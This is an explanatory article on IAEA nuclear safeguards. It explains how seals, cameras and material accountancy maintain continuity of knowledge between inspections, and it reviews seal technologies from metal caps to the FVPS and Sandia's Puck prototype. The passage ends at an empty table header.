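# Containment, Surveillance and Continuity of Knowledge in Nuclear Safeguards

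## What inspectors need to know between visits

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and technical checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their commitments on the use of nuclear material. Most countries have committed not to divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to nuclear weapons. Inspectors visit a facility, check its records and measure the material there. Containment and surveillance (C/S) is the branch of safeguards that covers the time between visits. It uses seals, cameras, radiation monitors and laser scanners, along with the walls and containers to which inspectors fit them.

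An inspector at a power reactor's spent fuel pool counts the assemblies (bundles of fuel rods handled as single units), compares them with the operator's list, measures the radiation from some of them, and finds no discrepancies. Three months later, the inspector returns and counts the same number. Fuel could still be missing, because the operator could have replaced an assembly with a dummy, or with a real one borrowed from another site for the inspection. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists both among the ways of concealing a diversion, along with falsifying records, tampering with the agency's equipment and obstructing inspectors' access. The inspector therefore has to measure the fuel again unless seals and surveillance images provide a trustworthy record of those three months. If they do, the inspector can check them and rely on the earlier measurement.

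Stationing inspectors on site permanently would also close the gap, and the rules allow for that at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Elsewhere they limit routine inspection to, for example, 50 person-days a year at a reactor or sealed store, where a person-day is one inspector with access for up to eight hours. The smallest facilities get at most one routine inspection a year. Inspectors must also announce most routine visits, at least 24 hours ahead where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% is involved and at least a week ahead otherwise. The system is therefore designed for inspectors to be away for long periods. At all but the smallest facilities, inspection must be sufficient to maintain "continuity of knowledge" of the material, but no more intensive than that requires.

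### States and agreements

The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, according to the summary of its annual safeguards statement. Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA, breaks the total down by type of agreement. It lists 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control. Of these, 137 also had an additional protocol in force, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan) had item-specific agreements, under which inspectors verify only the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement names. The other five were the nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA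 chooses from it. In 2024 it had material under safeguards at ten of these facilities.

Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency tries to detect three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. C/S mostly provides evidence about declared sites. A seal on a declared cask cannot reveal an undeclared plant, so the agency depends on other means to find one, such as environmental samples, satellite images and the access that an additional protocol allows.

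Each year the agency publishes a conclusion for each state, or for groups of states in the same position, but it cannot always reach one. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted "with grave concern" that the agency could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

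### Nuclear material accountancy

Accountancy works much like stocktaking in a warehouse with an outside auditor. The operator divides the facility into material balance areas, zones where it can determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, everything inside. It records each movement and periodically takes a physical inventory. The state reports the figures to the agency, whose inspectors check the records against each other and against their own measurements.

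At the end of each period the operator closes the balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The term in brackets is the inventory expected from the books. MUF, short for "material unaccounted for", is that amount minus PE. Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 400 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg. The expected inventory is 420 kg. If the operator finds 418 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

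Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on the kind of facility. If the facility handles material as countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. If it processes material as powder, liquid or gas, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error and material sticks in pipes and vessels. The agency then compares the MUF with its estimated uncertainty to judge whether honest error could explain it.

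At a large plant, that uncertainty can leave a large loss undetected. For plutonium reprocessing, the expected relative uncertainty in closing a balance is 1% (one standard deviation), which specialists derived from operating experience in the 1970s. The Rokkasho plant in Japan has a capacity of 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, an article from around 2016. On a single annual balance, a plant of that size could lose 80 kg of plutonium, enough for several weapons, within one standard deviation of ordinary error. This is a rough calculation, and operators can reduce the uncertainty by closing balances more often and improving their measurements. Still, errors of this size explain why the agency does not rely on accounts alone at such plants. For Rokkasho, it uses more than 20 purpose-built monitoring systems with hundreds of radiation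 detectors.

### How much material, and how soon

The working definition of "enough for a weapon" is a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacture, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below that level.

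The uranium figures count only the fissile isotope, uranium-235. At exactly 20% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 125 kg of uranium. At 5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,500 kg of uranium.

The time available depends on how long it would take to turn the diverted material into a finished metal component, which the agency calls the conversion time. In its estimates, the agency assumes that the necessary plants already exist, the diverter has tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

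For this reason, the agency sets timeliness goals. A timeliness goal is the time within which it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The customary goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium. The spent fuel pool example used three months because spent fuel is irradiated.

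| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Customary timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxides, other compounds or scrap | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

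Detection goals match the time needed to make weapon components least closely for the most dangerous material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared could turn diverted plutonium metal into weapon components in ten days at most, but the goal is to detect the diversion within one month. An inspector who visits every four weeks might discover the loss only after the components are finished.

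These intervals come from the Safeguards Criteria, a set of standard inspection requirements that the agency developed between 1988 and 1995 on the premise that any state might have the means to make a weapon from diverted material. They are not a fixed timetable for every country, because the agency now draws up a separate approach for many states. It analyses how each one could acquire weapon-usable material and sets the frequency and intensity of its checks accordingly.

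### Containment, surveillance and continuity of knowledge

The IAEA defines containment as the structural features of a facility, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Examples include the walls of a store and the lid of a cask. A determined operator with a crane and a cutting torch can open almost anything, and safeguards try to make sure that this leaves a trace rather than physically prevent it. A seal is therefore a device with a unique identity that shows whether someone has opened an enclosure, rather than a lock.

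Surveillance means collecting information through observation by inspectors or through recording devices, mostly cameras. An early IAEA article limited the term to observation that detects the movement of nuclear material, and called for instruments to show either that no material had left a place or that it had left only by legitimate routes. The 2022 definition also covers the containment, the agency's own equipment and activities on the site.

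Both definitions depend on continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken, trustworthy record that lets inspectors treat an earlier verification as still true of the same item or activity. The record must be unbroken because a gap of one night may be long enough to move a cask. Even a complete record is worthless if the operator could have forged it. The record must also concern the same item, since an intact seal on the wrong container is no use.

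The legal weight of these measures goes back to INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements that the agency published in 1972. Paragraph 29 calls accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance" and places C/S second, among the "important complementary measures". *The Increasing Importance of Containment and Surveillance in International Safeguards* (Brown and Good, 1979) opens with the same passage. This order makes sense because a measurement can establish that 8 kg of plutonium is in a container, while a seal can establish only that nobody has opened the container since. If the container never held any plutonium, an intact seal would not reveal the error.

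A broken seal or a stretch of blank images does not establish that material was diverted. Richter (2021) writes in *Containment and Surveillance* that C/S measures can only provide indications of diversion. Staff sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. To determine whether any material was diverted, inspectors go back and verify it.

Richter also argues that the role of C/S has grown in modern plants, such as those for commercial reprocessing, mixed uranium-plutonium fuel fabrication and long-term storage. That seems right, though the reasons differ by facility. In a reprocessing plant, measurement errors leave uncertainty in the material accounts that other evidence has to reduce. In a long-term store, the accounts are exact but are based on old measurements that nobody can easily repeat, so confidence in them depends on the C/S record since then. Where re-measurement is difficult,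 the agency normally applies dual C/S, which means two independent devices covering the same route.

### From film cameras to networks

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Early inspectors had little C/S equipment and no optical surveillance, according to Drayer's *Containment and surveillance*. From 1972, comprehensive agreements brought whole national fuel cycles under safeguards, and technical advances in the 1980s made more equipment available. By the late 1980s the agency had about 200 twin Minolta film camera systems in the field. Its staff had grown more slowly, to just over 200 designated inspectors at the end of 1990, according to a companion version of the paper with the same title.

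Digital cameras later replaced film, and encryption allowed the agency to receive data remotely. By about 2016 it had more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide, according to an IAEA article. The article's overview gives the number of radiation monitors and other sensors as 400, but the head of the team responsible gives it as 700, across roughly 160 systems in more than 40 countries. Some of this equipment sent data securely to the agency in real time, and the rest stored it until an inspector reviewed it on site. These counts are a decade old and indicate only the order of magnitude.

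The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two per location for the year, though inspectors spread their time very unevenly and go most often to the places with the most sensitive material.

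## How seals and cameras are combined with material accountancy

Seals and cameras protect measurements of nuclear material rather than making them, so planners design containment and surveillance around those measurements. They start by listing every technically possible way material could leave an area, however unlikely, a step the IAEA calls diversion path analysis. They then choose a device for each path. Before inspectors install the devices, planners also decide which results will count as conclusive and what inspectors must remeasure when a result is inconclusive.

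### A store with a door, a crane and a hatch

A hypothetical store holds 100 shielded containers, each with 4 kg of unirradiated plutonium. Two containers hold a significant quantity, and the customary timeliness goal is one month. The containers are too heavy to move without the overhead crane. Staff use the door most days and open a roof hatch about once a year to bring in large equipment. Inspectors have measured the plutonium and are about to leave.

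The operator could use the crane to carry a container to the door and load it onto a vehicle, or to lift it out through the hatch. Someone could also open a container where it stands and carry the plutonium out by hand, without using the crane, or could cut through a wall. Planners identify these paths from the design information, the drawings and descriptions that the state has to supply.

The choice of device depends largely on how often staff have a legitimate reason to use the route. Staff would have to break a seal on the door every day, so the door needs a camera. A seal suits the hatch, which stays shut for months. A second camera on the crane covers both ways of removing a whole container, and a seal on each lid covers removal by hand.

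According to training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, the interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal, and it takes two images to show which way an item moved. If the crane needs 20 minutes to bring a container to the door, a camera that takes a picture every five minutes will record the move about four times, while one that takes a picture every half hour could miss it. According to the slides, containment also matters as much as the seal that closes it. An intact seal on the hatch is weak evidence that nothing was removed if the roof beside it has a patched hole.

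| Path | Device | Conclusive evidence that nobody used it | If the result is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole container through the door | Cameras on the door and crane | Complete, genuine images in which every movement matches the operator's declarations | Count the containers and check each one's identity and lid seal |
| Whole container through the hatch | Seal on the hatch; camera on the crane | Intact, genuine seal on a sound hatch, or a complete crane record with no such lift | Count and check, if both devices have failed |
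| Plutonium removed by hand | Seal on each lid | Intact, genuine seal on an undamaged container | Measure that container |
| Through a wall, floor or roof | Inspectors' examination of the structure | No sign of cutting or repair | Count and check |

A result is conclusive if it establishes whether anyone used the path, even if the answer is unwelcome, as when clear pictures show an undeclared container leaving. It is inconclusive if inspectors still cannot tell, for example because the lights failed for two nights or a forklift crushed a seal.

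If both cameras recorded only darkness for those two nights, the intact hatch seal would still show that nothing left through the hatch, but a container could have gone through the door. The inspectors therefore count the 100 containers and check their identities and lid seals. If everything is in order, they need not measure any plutonium. If three lid seals are damaged, they measure the plutonium in those three containers. The devices are planned together because the lid seals limit how much plutonium the inspectors must measure after a camera failure. This example does not cover larger failures, in which little of the record survives.

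The agency's standing advisory group on safeguards, SAGSI, set out the general principle that inspectors need not remeasure material under C/S that gives "sufficient assurance against circumvention or defeat by any realistic means". Yellin and Walford, who report this principle, note that "sufficient" is not defined.

### What the devices save

Without seals or cameras, inspectors would have to measure containers at every monthly visit. They could take a random sample, but two missing containers in a hundred are hard to hit. If inspectors measure *n* containers, the probability that they miss both of the emptied ones is

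(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*) / (100 × 99)

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors must measure 69 per visit, or about 760 over the eleven visits between annual inventories. If each measurement takes half an hour, each visit requires more than four eight-hour days of measuring. With containment and surveillance in place, inspectors can spend most of those visits checking seals and reviewing images.

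Seals also preserve the quality of the original measurement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) puts the accuracy of non-destructive methods, which measure radiation from a closed item, at a few per cent. Laboratory analysis is typically accurate to better than 1%, but inspectors have to take samples from the container and send them away. If the non-destructive measurement is off by 3%, an operator could remove 120 g from each 4 kg container without any single reading looking abnormal, or 12 kg from 100 containers. Averaging the readings would reveal some of the loss, but not the part hidden by an error common to all of them, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument. If the containers were sealed, the operator would also have to defeat 100 seals.

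According to the same IAEA handbook, C/S is also meant to provide assurance that material follows predetermined routes and that operators account for it at the correct measurement points. In the store, inspectors might put a neutron counter beside the door to measure every container that leaves. Its readings are a complete account of departures only if nothing can leave by the hatch, so the hatch seal supports the accounts even if nobody goes near the hatch all year. Richter points out that, under the European version of the model agreement, inspectors are to use C/S in this way to concentrate their measurements at key points.

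Inspectors also need C/S during a visit. While they are counting containers at one end of the store, the operator could move some they have already counted to the other end, to be counted again. Temporary seals prevent this. If material arrives that inspectors don't have time to measure, they can seal it until they can measure it, which the IAEA calls "freezing" it.

Material accounts in turn provide information that seals and cameras cannot. According to a 1977 IAEA article, a film camera could record the movement of a shipping cask but not the number of fuel elements inside. Radiation monitors have since provided some of this information at some facilities. An ordinary camera still cannot, so inspectors compare its images with the operator's records and their own measurements.

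### Why large plants depend on C/S more

In a plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid, the error in the material balance grows with the amount of plutonium handled, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The table uses the 1% uncertainty expected for reprocessing. It assumes normally distributed errors, one balance a year and an alarm threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

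| Plutonium handled per year | One standard deviation | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 95% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

In a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, measurement error alone can be as large as a significant quantity (8 kg). At 8,000 kg a year, about the capacity of Rokkasho, a statistical test of the material balance would raise an alarm 6% of the time if 8 kg were missing and 5% of the time if nothing were. More frequent balances improve detection, but it still gets harder as throughput grows. Richter concludes that the detection probability has doubtful significance for large commercial plants. He adds that the legal role of containment and surveillance dates from a time when people gave little thought to such plants.

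C/S can detect material leaving through undeclared exits, though it does not reduce the measurement error. A camera or radiation monitor can detect a canister leaving this way equally well whether the plant handles 240 kg a year or 8,000 kg. If the devices cover every undeclared exit, the diverter has to use a declared one, for instance by hiding plutonium in a waste drum and understating the contents. Only a measurement at that exit can detect this.

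### Dual C/S and common causes of failure

In 1977 the IAEA warned that, unless duplicate instruments were in use, an instrument failure could force inspectors to re-establish the whole inventory, "a very costly and time-consuming task". Under dual C/S, which uses two independent devices, a conclusive result from one is enough if the other fails. However, if either device gives clear evidence of interference, inspectors have to investigate, even if the result from the other is reassuring.

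The value of a second device depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the other. Assume, purely for illustration, that each of two systems gives an inconclusive result 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together in

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04% of cases

Now assume that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. The shared causes account for 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The other failures still coincide by chance, with probability (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.000324. Together:

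0.002 + 0.000324 ≈ 0.0023, or about 0.23% of cases

In 10,000 checks, one system would leave 200 results unresolved, two independent systems would leave 4, and two systems with some shared causes of failure would leave 23. Of those 23, 20 come from the tenth of each system's failures that have a shared cause. More reliable devices would hardly help unless they also removed the shared causes.

Two cameras side by side are poor backups for each other, because both fail if the room goes dark. A camera and a metal seal work much better together, because darkness does not affect the seal and a forklift that crushes the seal will probably not damage the camera. An electronic seal that stores its data on the camera's recorder is less independent of the camera, because a disk failure could destroy both records.

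The calculated chance that both devices fail at once applies only to accidental failures. If one person has access to both devices, or one method of tampering defeats both, a diverter will exploit that to make them fail together. Planners therefore look for devices that work on different physical principles, are vulnerable to different kinds of tampering, and have separate power supplies.

### Can C/S carry weight of its own?

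Inspectors can express an accountancy result as a quantity with an error bar and use the error to calculate the probability of detecting a given loss. Containment and surveillance (C/S) gives them a statement such as "no sign of interference", and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to it. Without a common scale, planners cannot work out how many measurements a seal can replace.

European specialists tried early to produce such a scale. The European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) set up a C/S working group in June 1979. Its aims included quantifying the assurance that C/S gives, both alone and combined with accountancy, and by 1980 it had decided on a procedure (Crutzen, 1980, *Report on the Work of the ESARDA Working Group*). The difficulty was apparent by 1986, when the ESARDA Bulletin (1986) noted that the criteria used to judge measurement techniques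 did not apply directly to C/S and that reviewers had had to modify them.

According to Yellin and Walford, an IAEA advisory group acknowledged in late 1988 that nobody could express the detection performance of containment and surveillance (C/S) in numbers comparable to those of accountancy. The group still thought that specialists could compare alternative devices in a structured way by judging each against a defined function. An expert group met in Vienna in October 1989 to examine two methods for doing this, one from the IAEA and one from Walford.

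Some twenty years later, the ESARDA group was still working on the problem but had given up its original aim. Gonçalves, Funk and Richter state in *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance* that C/S results involve some subjective judgement and that a quantitative mathematical approach is "not conceivable". Their alternative is to derive a list of requirements from the facility's design and the possible diversion scenarios, then rate candidate devices against it.

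The group tried this on seals for the lids of spent fuel casks. It scored each seal from −1 (no compliance) to +1 (good) on criteria such as wire diameter, radiation tolerance and whether inspectors could check it on the spot. On the seven requirements listed in the paper, a simple metal seal totalled −1, a fibre-optic seal −1.5 and an electronic seal called VACOSS +4.5. These totals deserve little trust. VACOSS scored −1 for working in a strong radiation field, an obvious concern on a spent fuel cask, but points for features such as a time stamp offset this. None of the seven requirements covers how hard the seal is to forge or bypass. Richter's institute, at Jülich in Germany, had also developed VACOSS. Gonçalves and colleagues say that the method is unfinished and that they do not know how to weigh cost, radiation exposure and reliability against each other.

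Distinguishing equipment breakdown from deliberate defeat resolves part of the disagreement. Engineers can record how often cameras lose images or batteries die, and figures like the assumed 2% above could come from those records. Successful deceptions leave no record, so they cannot be counted. Past attempts would also be a poor guide to an opponent who studies the device and picks its weakest point. The sceptics are therefore right that C/S has no detection probability in the sense used in material accountancy.

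Containment and surveillance (C/S) need not remain a minor supplement to material accountancy. Richter observes that inspectors can calculate a detection probability only where they periodically measure inventories and flows. They do neither in a store of sealed casks that nobody intends to open. After the original measurement, safeguards there already rely mainly on C/S, although inspectors have no figure for how much it contributes.

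### From fixed criteria to State-level approaches

For years the agency handled this uncertainty with uniform rules, the Safeguards Criteria. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, traces them to 1987, when a new head of safeguards wanted more consistency between countries. They took effect in 1991. Larrimore, who was technical secretary of the project that drafted them and so is not a neutral judge, reports good early experience with dual C/S under the Criteria and further refinements to its rules by 1996.

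States with large nuclear industries complained that the IAEA inspected them too much, and critics called the Criteria too prescriptive and inflexible. In the early 2000s the IAEA began writing separate approaches for individual states. It started with states where it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and it reduced its checks at some of their facilities below the level in the Criteria.

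For a state with a comprehensive agreement, planners now analyse acquisition paths rather than just the exits of one building. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which the state could obtain a significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. For example, the state could divert declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium at a hidden site. A camera over the spent fuel covers the first step, and its importance depends partly on how well the agency can detect the others. Two identical stores in different countries may therefore get different combinations of seals, cameras and visits.

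Treating states differently raises concerns about favouritism. According to Larrimore, the IAEA adopted "differentiation without discrimination" as a guiding principle. In its formal answer, the agency limits the grounds for different treatment to six factors that it says it assesses objectively. It also excludes judgements about a state's intentions from the path analysis. The factors include the state's fuel cycle, its cooperation with inspectors, and whether certain measures are practical there. For example, where a state allows remote data transmission, planners can use it instead of some visits.

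The new approach still requires judgement about C/S. Planners set a performance target for each technical objective. The IAEA's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. Planners can calculate how much a programme of measurements contributes to such a target, but they have to estimate the contribution of a seal or a camera. The Criteria also remain the main basis for planning wherever the IAEA has not written a State-level approach, and Larrimore notes that they are still used in states with item-specific agreements.

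## Seals and how they show tampering

In the example of the plutonium store, inspectors seal the roof hatch and the lids of 100 containers. When they return, they have to establish that each seal is the one they attached and that nobody has opened it. If they looked only for damage, the operator could cut off a seal, empty the container and attach an undamaged copy. Checking only the seal's identity would not reveal whether the operator had opened the genuine seal and closed it again.

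A sealing system has three parts: an enclosure around the material, a wire or fibre loop that holds the enclosure shut, and a seal body that joins the ends of the loop. Inspectors have to examine all three. An intact seal is weaker evidence if the enclosure has a patched hole, so they check the container, using laser scanners for some types. A loose loop may slip off over a handle, and a skilled person may be able to rejoin a cut wire.

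Seals show tampering but do not prevent it, and wire cutters will remove the most common kind. Besides nuclear material, inspectors seal important plant equipment and their own cameras, because a diverter might want to get at these too.

### The metal cap seal

Since the 1960s, the IAEA has used the metal cap seal, a single-use copper and brass device no larger than a coin. The inspector passes a multistrand wire around whatever has to stay shut, brings it through the base of the seal and snaps a double copper cap on top.

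Every seal has a number, but because a forger can copy it, staff also put random scratches and smears of solder on the inside surfaces, which are hidden while the seal is closed. They record an image of these marks before the seal goes into use. According to the IAEA, the inspector on the next visit examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes the wire and both halves of the seal back to Vienna. Staff there compare the marks inside with the earlier image.

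Metal seals are cheap and quick to attach but slow to examine. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, staff checked about 20,000 a year, or about 80 every working day, and the visual comparison was very labour-intensive.

The result also comes late. Inspectors put on a new seal before they leave, so if examiners in Vienna find that the old seal was forged, the container has already spent some time under its replacement. Inspectors then have to go back and measure the contents. For unirradiated plutonium, the timeliness goal is one month, and sending the seal to Vienna and waiting for its examination use up part of that month.

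### Random patterns that inspectors can read on site

Other seals also carry a random mark, but an inspector can read it without removing the seal. In the COBRA seal, a loop of many thin plastic optical fibres replaces the wire. Closing the seal body cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light into the ends of the loop, a magnified view shows a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern immediately after attaching the seal and compares it with a second image on the next visit.

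Two seals are very unlikely to share a pattern by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a loop has 50 fibres and that each is equally likely to appear bright or dark. The number of possible patterns is

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

Among 20,000 such seals there are about 200 million pairs, so the chance that any two of them match is around 1 in 5 million. This calculation covers only chance matches, not forgery. A forger has to reproduce one particular pattern, which is difficult because each feature must be put in the right place. A later version, COBRA V, makes this harder with reflective metal particles that settle at random in the plastic body during moulding. They appear in the same image as the fibres, so a forger would have to copy both.

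The fibres also show whether someone has opened the loop. A cut fibre stops carrying light, and to hide the cut a diverter would have to rejoin the two original ends of every fibre.

Inspectors can seal containers under water with ultrasonic bolts. Each one replaces an ordinary bolt in the container's lid. It contains randomly arranged metal discs and a pin that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. To check the seal, an inspector lowers a reader onto the bolt. The reader sends pulses of ultrasound into it and compares the echoes with those recorded on the day of installation.

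If the pin has broken, the reader detects this and can still identify the bolt from the discs. Inspectors can therefore distinguish a genuine bolt, which staff can break by accident, from a forged one, which someone must have installed deliberately. According to the IAEA, these bolts are insensitive to radiation and can last for decades. Inspectors use them on stacks of fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design, and on containers for other spent fuel.

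### Seals for a day or a journey

Adhesive seals are strips of tape that deform visibly if someone peels them off and sticks them back. The IAEA limits their use to 24 hours, which is long enough for overnight sealing during an inventory.

Samples on their way to a laboratory also need protection, since an operator could hide a loss by swapping the sample. The inspector puts the vial in a plastic container and presses on a cover, after which the laboratory can reach the vial only by cutting the container open. Moulding burns a random swirl into each container, which the laboratory checks against a reference image that came with the container.

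### Electronic seals

The seals described so far can show an inspector that someone opened them, but not when. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) records the date, time and duration of each opening. It sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about every 125 milliseconds. To cut the loop and rejoin it between pulses, someone would have to line up two fibre ends, each with a light-carrying core 9 micrometres across, within that time. In 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to do this.

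The electronic seal's log is most useful where staff have a legitimate reason to open the seal. For example, they might open the roof hatch of the plutonium store from 9:00 to 11:30 one morning to bring in a ventilation unit. If inspectors found a broken metal seal, they would have to search the crane camera's images for the whole period since their last visit. With the electronic log, they can start with the images from those two and a half hours. They still need the images because the seal cannot record what went through the hatch.

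Facility staff can also attach an EOSS, provided inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. This saves inspectors a visit, but they then need other evidence, such as camera images, of what was inside when the loop closed.

The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal can secure a whole row of containers. Up to 32 seals can share one connection, and inspectors can read them from a distance. A related seal, the T-1, sends its data by radio instead of over a cable.

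The EOSS also has defences against tampering with its electronics. Microswitches detect anyone opening the housing, and a layer of fine wires on the inside detects drilling. In either case the seal erases the cryptographic keys that prove its data are genuine, and becomes unusable. The main power supply is two lithium AA cells, which last about two years unless the site provides external power. If the main supply fails, an emergency battery with a life of about ten years keeps these defences working.

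Equipment breakdowns seem to be rare. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the availability of its electronic seals, digital cameras and other unattended systems above 99.9%. This figure, based on the number of failures divided by the number of systems in use, is good evidence of reliability but does not measure resistance to tampering.

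### Replacing the metal cap seal

The IAEA has been trying to improve on the metal cap seal for years. In 2011 it planned to keep the seal but automate the examination. A laser would read the metal's natural texture as a signature, and an eddy current probe, which finds breaks in metal by inducing small currents in it, would test the wire. The agency expected to use the probe in the field in 2012, and expected inspectors to be able to check seals on site once every seal had a laser signature.

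In 2020, the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* invited companies and individuals to submit ideas for a new passive loop seal, one without electronics or a power supply. It asked whether inspectors could authenticate a seal without breaking it and taking it back to Vienna, and whether new materials could make tampering more obvious. Proposals were due by 27 July.

The agency published about 40 requirements with the call, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. Inspectors had to be able to check the seal in place and attach it with few tools. Each seal needed an identity that nobody could reproduce, and its body had to show damage and survive both a fall from 1.2 metres and a person stepping on it. The most demanding request was that the seal withstand up to three years' exposure to temperatures between −50 and +150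 °C. An earlier Sandia presentation with the same title (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) adds that the wire had to stay in the seal under a constant pull of up to 30 kg.

The demands on a seal conflict with one another. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, by agency staff Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), describes a balance between cost, security and ease of use. Cost is a serious constraint because inspectors use seals by the thousand and often throw them away after one use. The paper also mentions a less technical obstacle to replacing the metal seal, which had become part of the culture of safeguards.

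The new design, the field verifiable passive seal (FVPS), came from a project inside the IAEA. It is made from aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into the surfaces of its parts. An inspector can attach it without tools, and it needs no battery or maintenance. On the next visit, the inspector checks it in place with a handheld reader and reference photographs, and gets the result immediately. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, and where and when, which inspectors used to write down by hand.

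The FVPS removes the delay that is the metal cap's main weakness. But inspectors examine it at the facility under inspection instead of in a laboratory the agency controls, so they must be able to trust the reading device as well as the seal.

When the IAEA demonstrated the FVPS in 2022, it had made a small number for early use and planned to expand from 2023. It said the new seal would eventually replace all the copper and brass ones. In mid-2024, the IAEA reported that the FVPS "is starting to replace" the old seal. In its report on the period to June 2025, it wrote that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one. Neither report gives the number of seals in use.

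Metal cap seals and their replacements are probably both still in use in 2026. The changeover will take years because inspectors may leave a seal on a container for three years or longer. Even if inspectors had stopped attaching metal caps at the end of 2023, some would still have been in place in 2026, and staff in Vienna would have had to examine them.

The agency has also begun to replace the EOSS. By June 2025 it had installed the successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, in eight facilities in four states. It finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

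### A seal that turns black

While the IAEA was designing the FVPS, Sandia worked on a seal called the Puck that would make tampering visible to the naked eye. It is a transparent acrylic disc, 30 mm across and 15 mm high, full of coloured fragments of water-absorbing beads. The beads have soaked up L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that turns dark brown when it reacts with oxygen. The fragments keep their colours as long as the shell is airtight. If someone drills into it, air enters and the contents irreversibly turn black within an hour or two.

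The random arrangement of the fragments also identifies the seal. The wire goes through the body in one direction only, like a cable tie. Pulling it back hard enough collapses a small plastic cone and lets in air. The airtight shell thus protects against both drilling and removal of the wire.

Threading the wire is the weak point, because the wire has to pierce the shell without letting in any air. Sandia used soft, rubber-like plugs that close around the wire. Of 83 Pucks in the main batch, one turned black when the researchers took it out of its air-free chamber, and four more did when they inserted the wire. In mechanical tests, the rest survived falls from three metres and a load of about 160 kg.

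Pucks kept at 55 and 70 °C darkened noticeably within four days, although the IAEA had asked for them to last years at up to 150 °C. At room temperature they darkened over two to four months. White and colleagues attributed the darkening to the plugs, which seem to dry out and become porous. When they compared designs, only Pucks without plugs lasted more than four months without darkening, but those cannot hold a wire.

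*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, 2024), a set of slides for the same conference, reports that about 20 seals in this comparison, roughly a quarter of the total, had given a false alarm after 128 days. The designs varied, so the rate is only a rough guide to how a finished product would perform. But at that rate, 1,000 seals would produce some 250 false alarms in about four months, and inspectors would have to measure the contents again after each one.

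Most of the aged seals still turned fully black when the researchers drilled into them, so the chemistry still worked. The exceptions were Pucks directly against a neutron source, which were already so dark that drilling made no visible difference. A diverter could exploit this by warming a seal until it darkened and then blaming its age. White suggests that ageing might help to identify individual seals, since it would be hard to counterfeit. That seems optimistic, because inspectors would be comparing a changing seal with an old photograph.

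The Puck is still a research prototype. In 2024, Sandia was looking for better plug materials and working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a version with a chip that would monitor the wire and that inspectors could read from a distance.

### Choosing and managing seals

| Seal | Power | Where inspectors check it | Time to result | Lifetime | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
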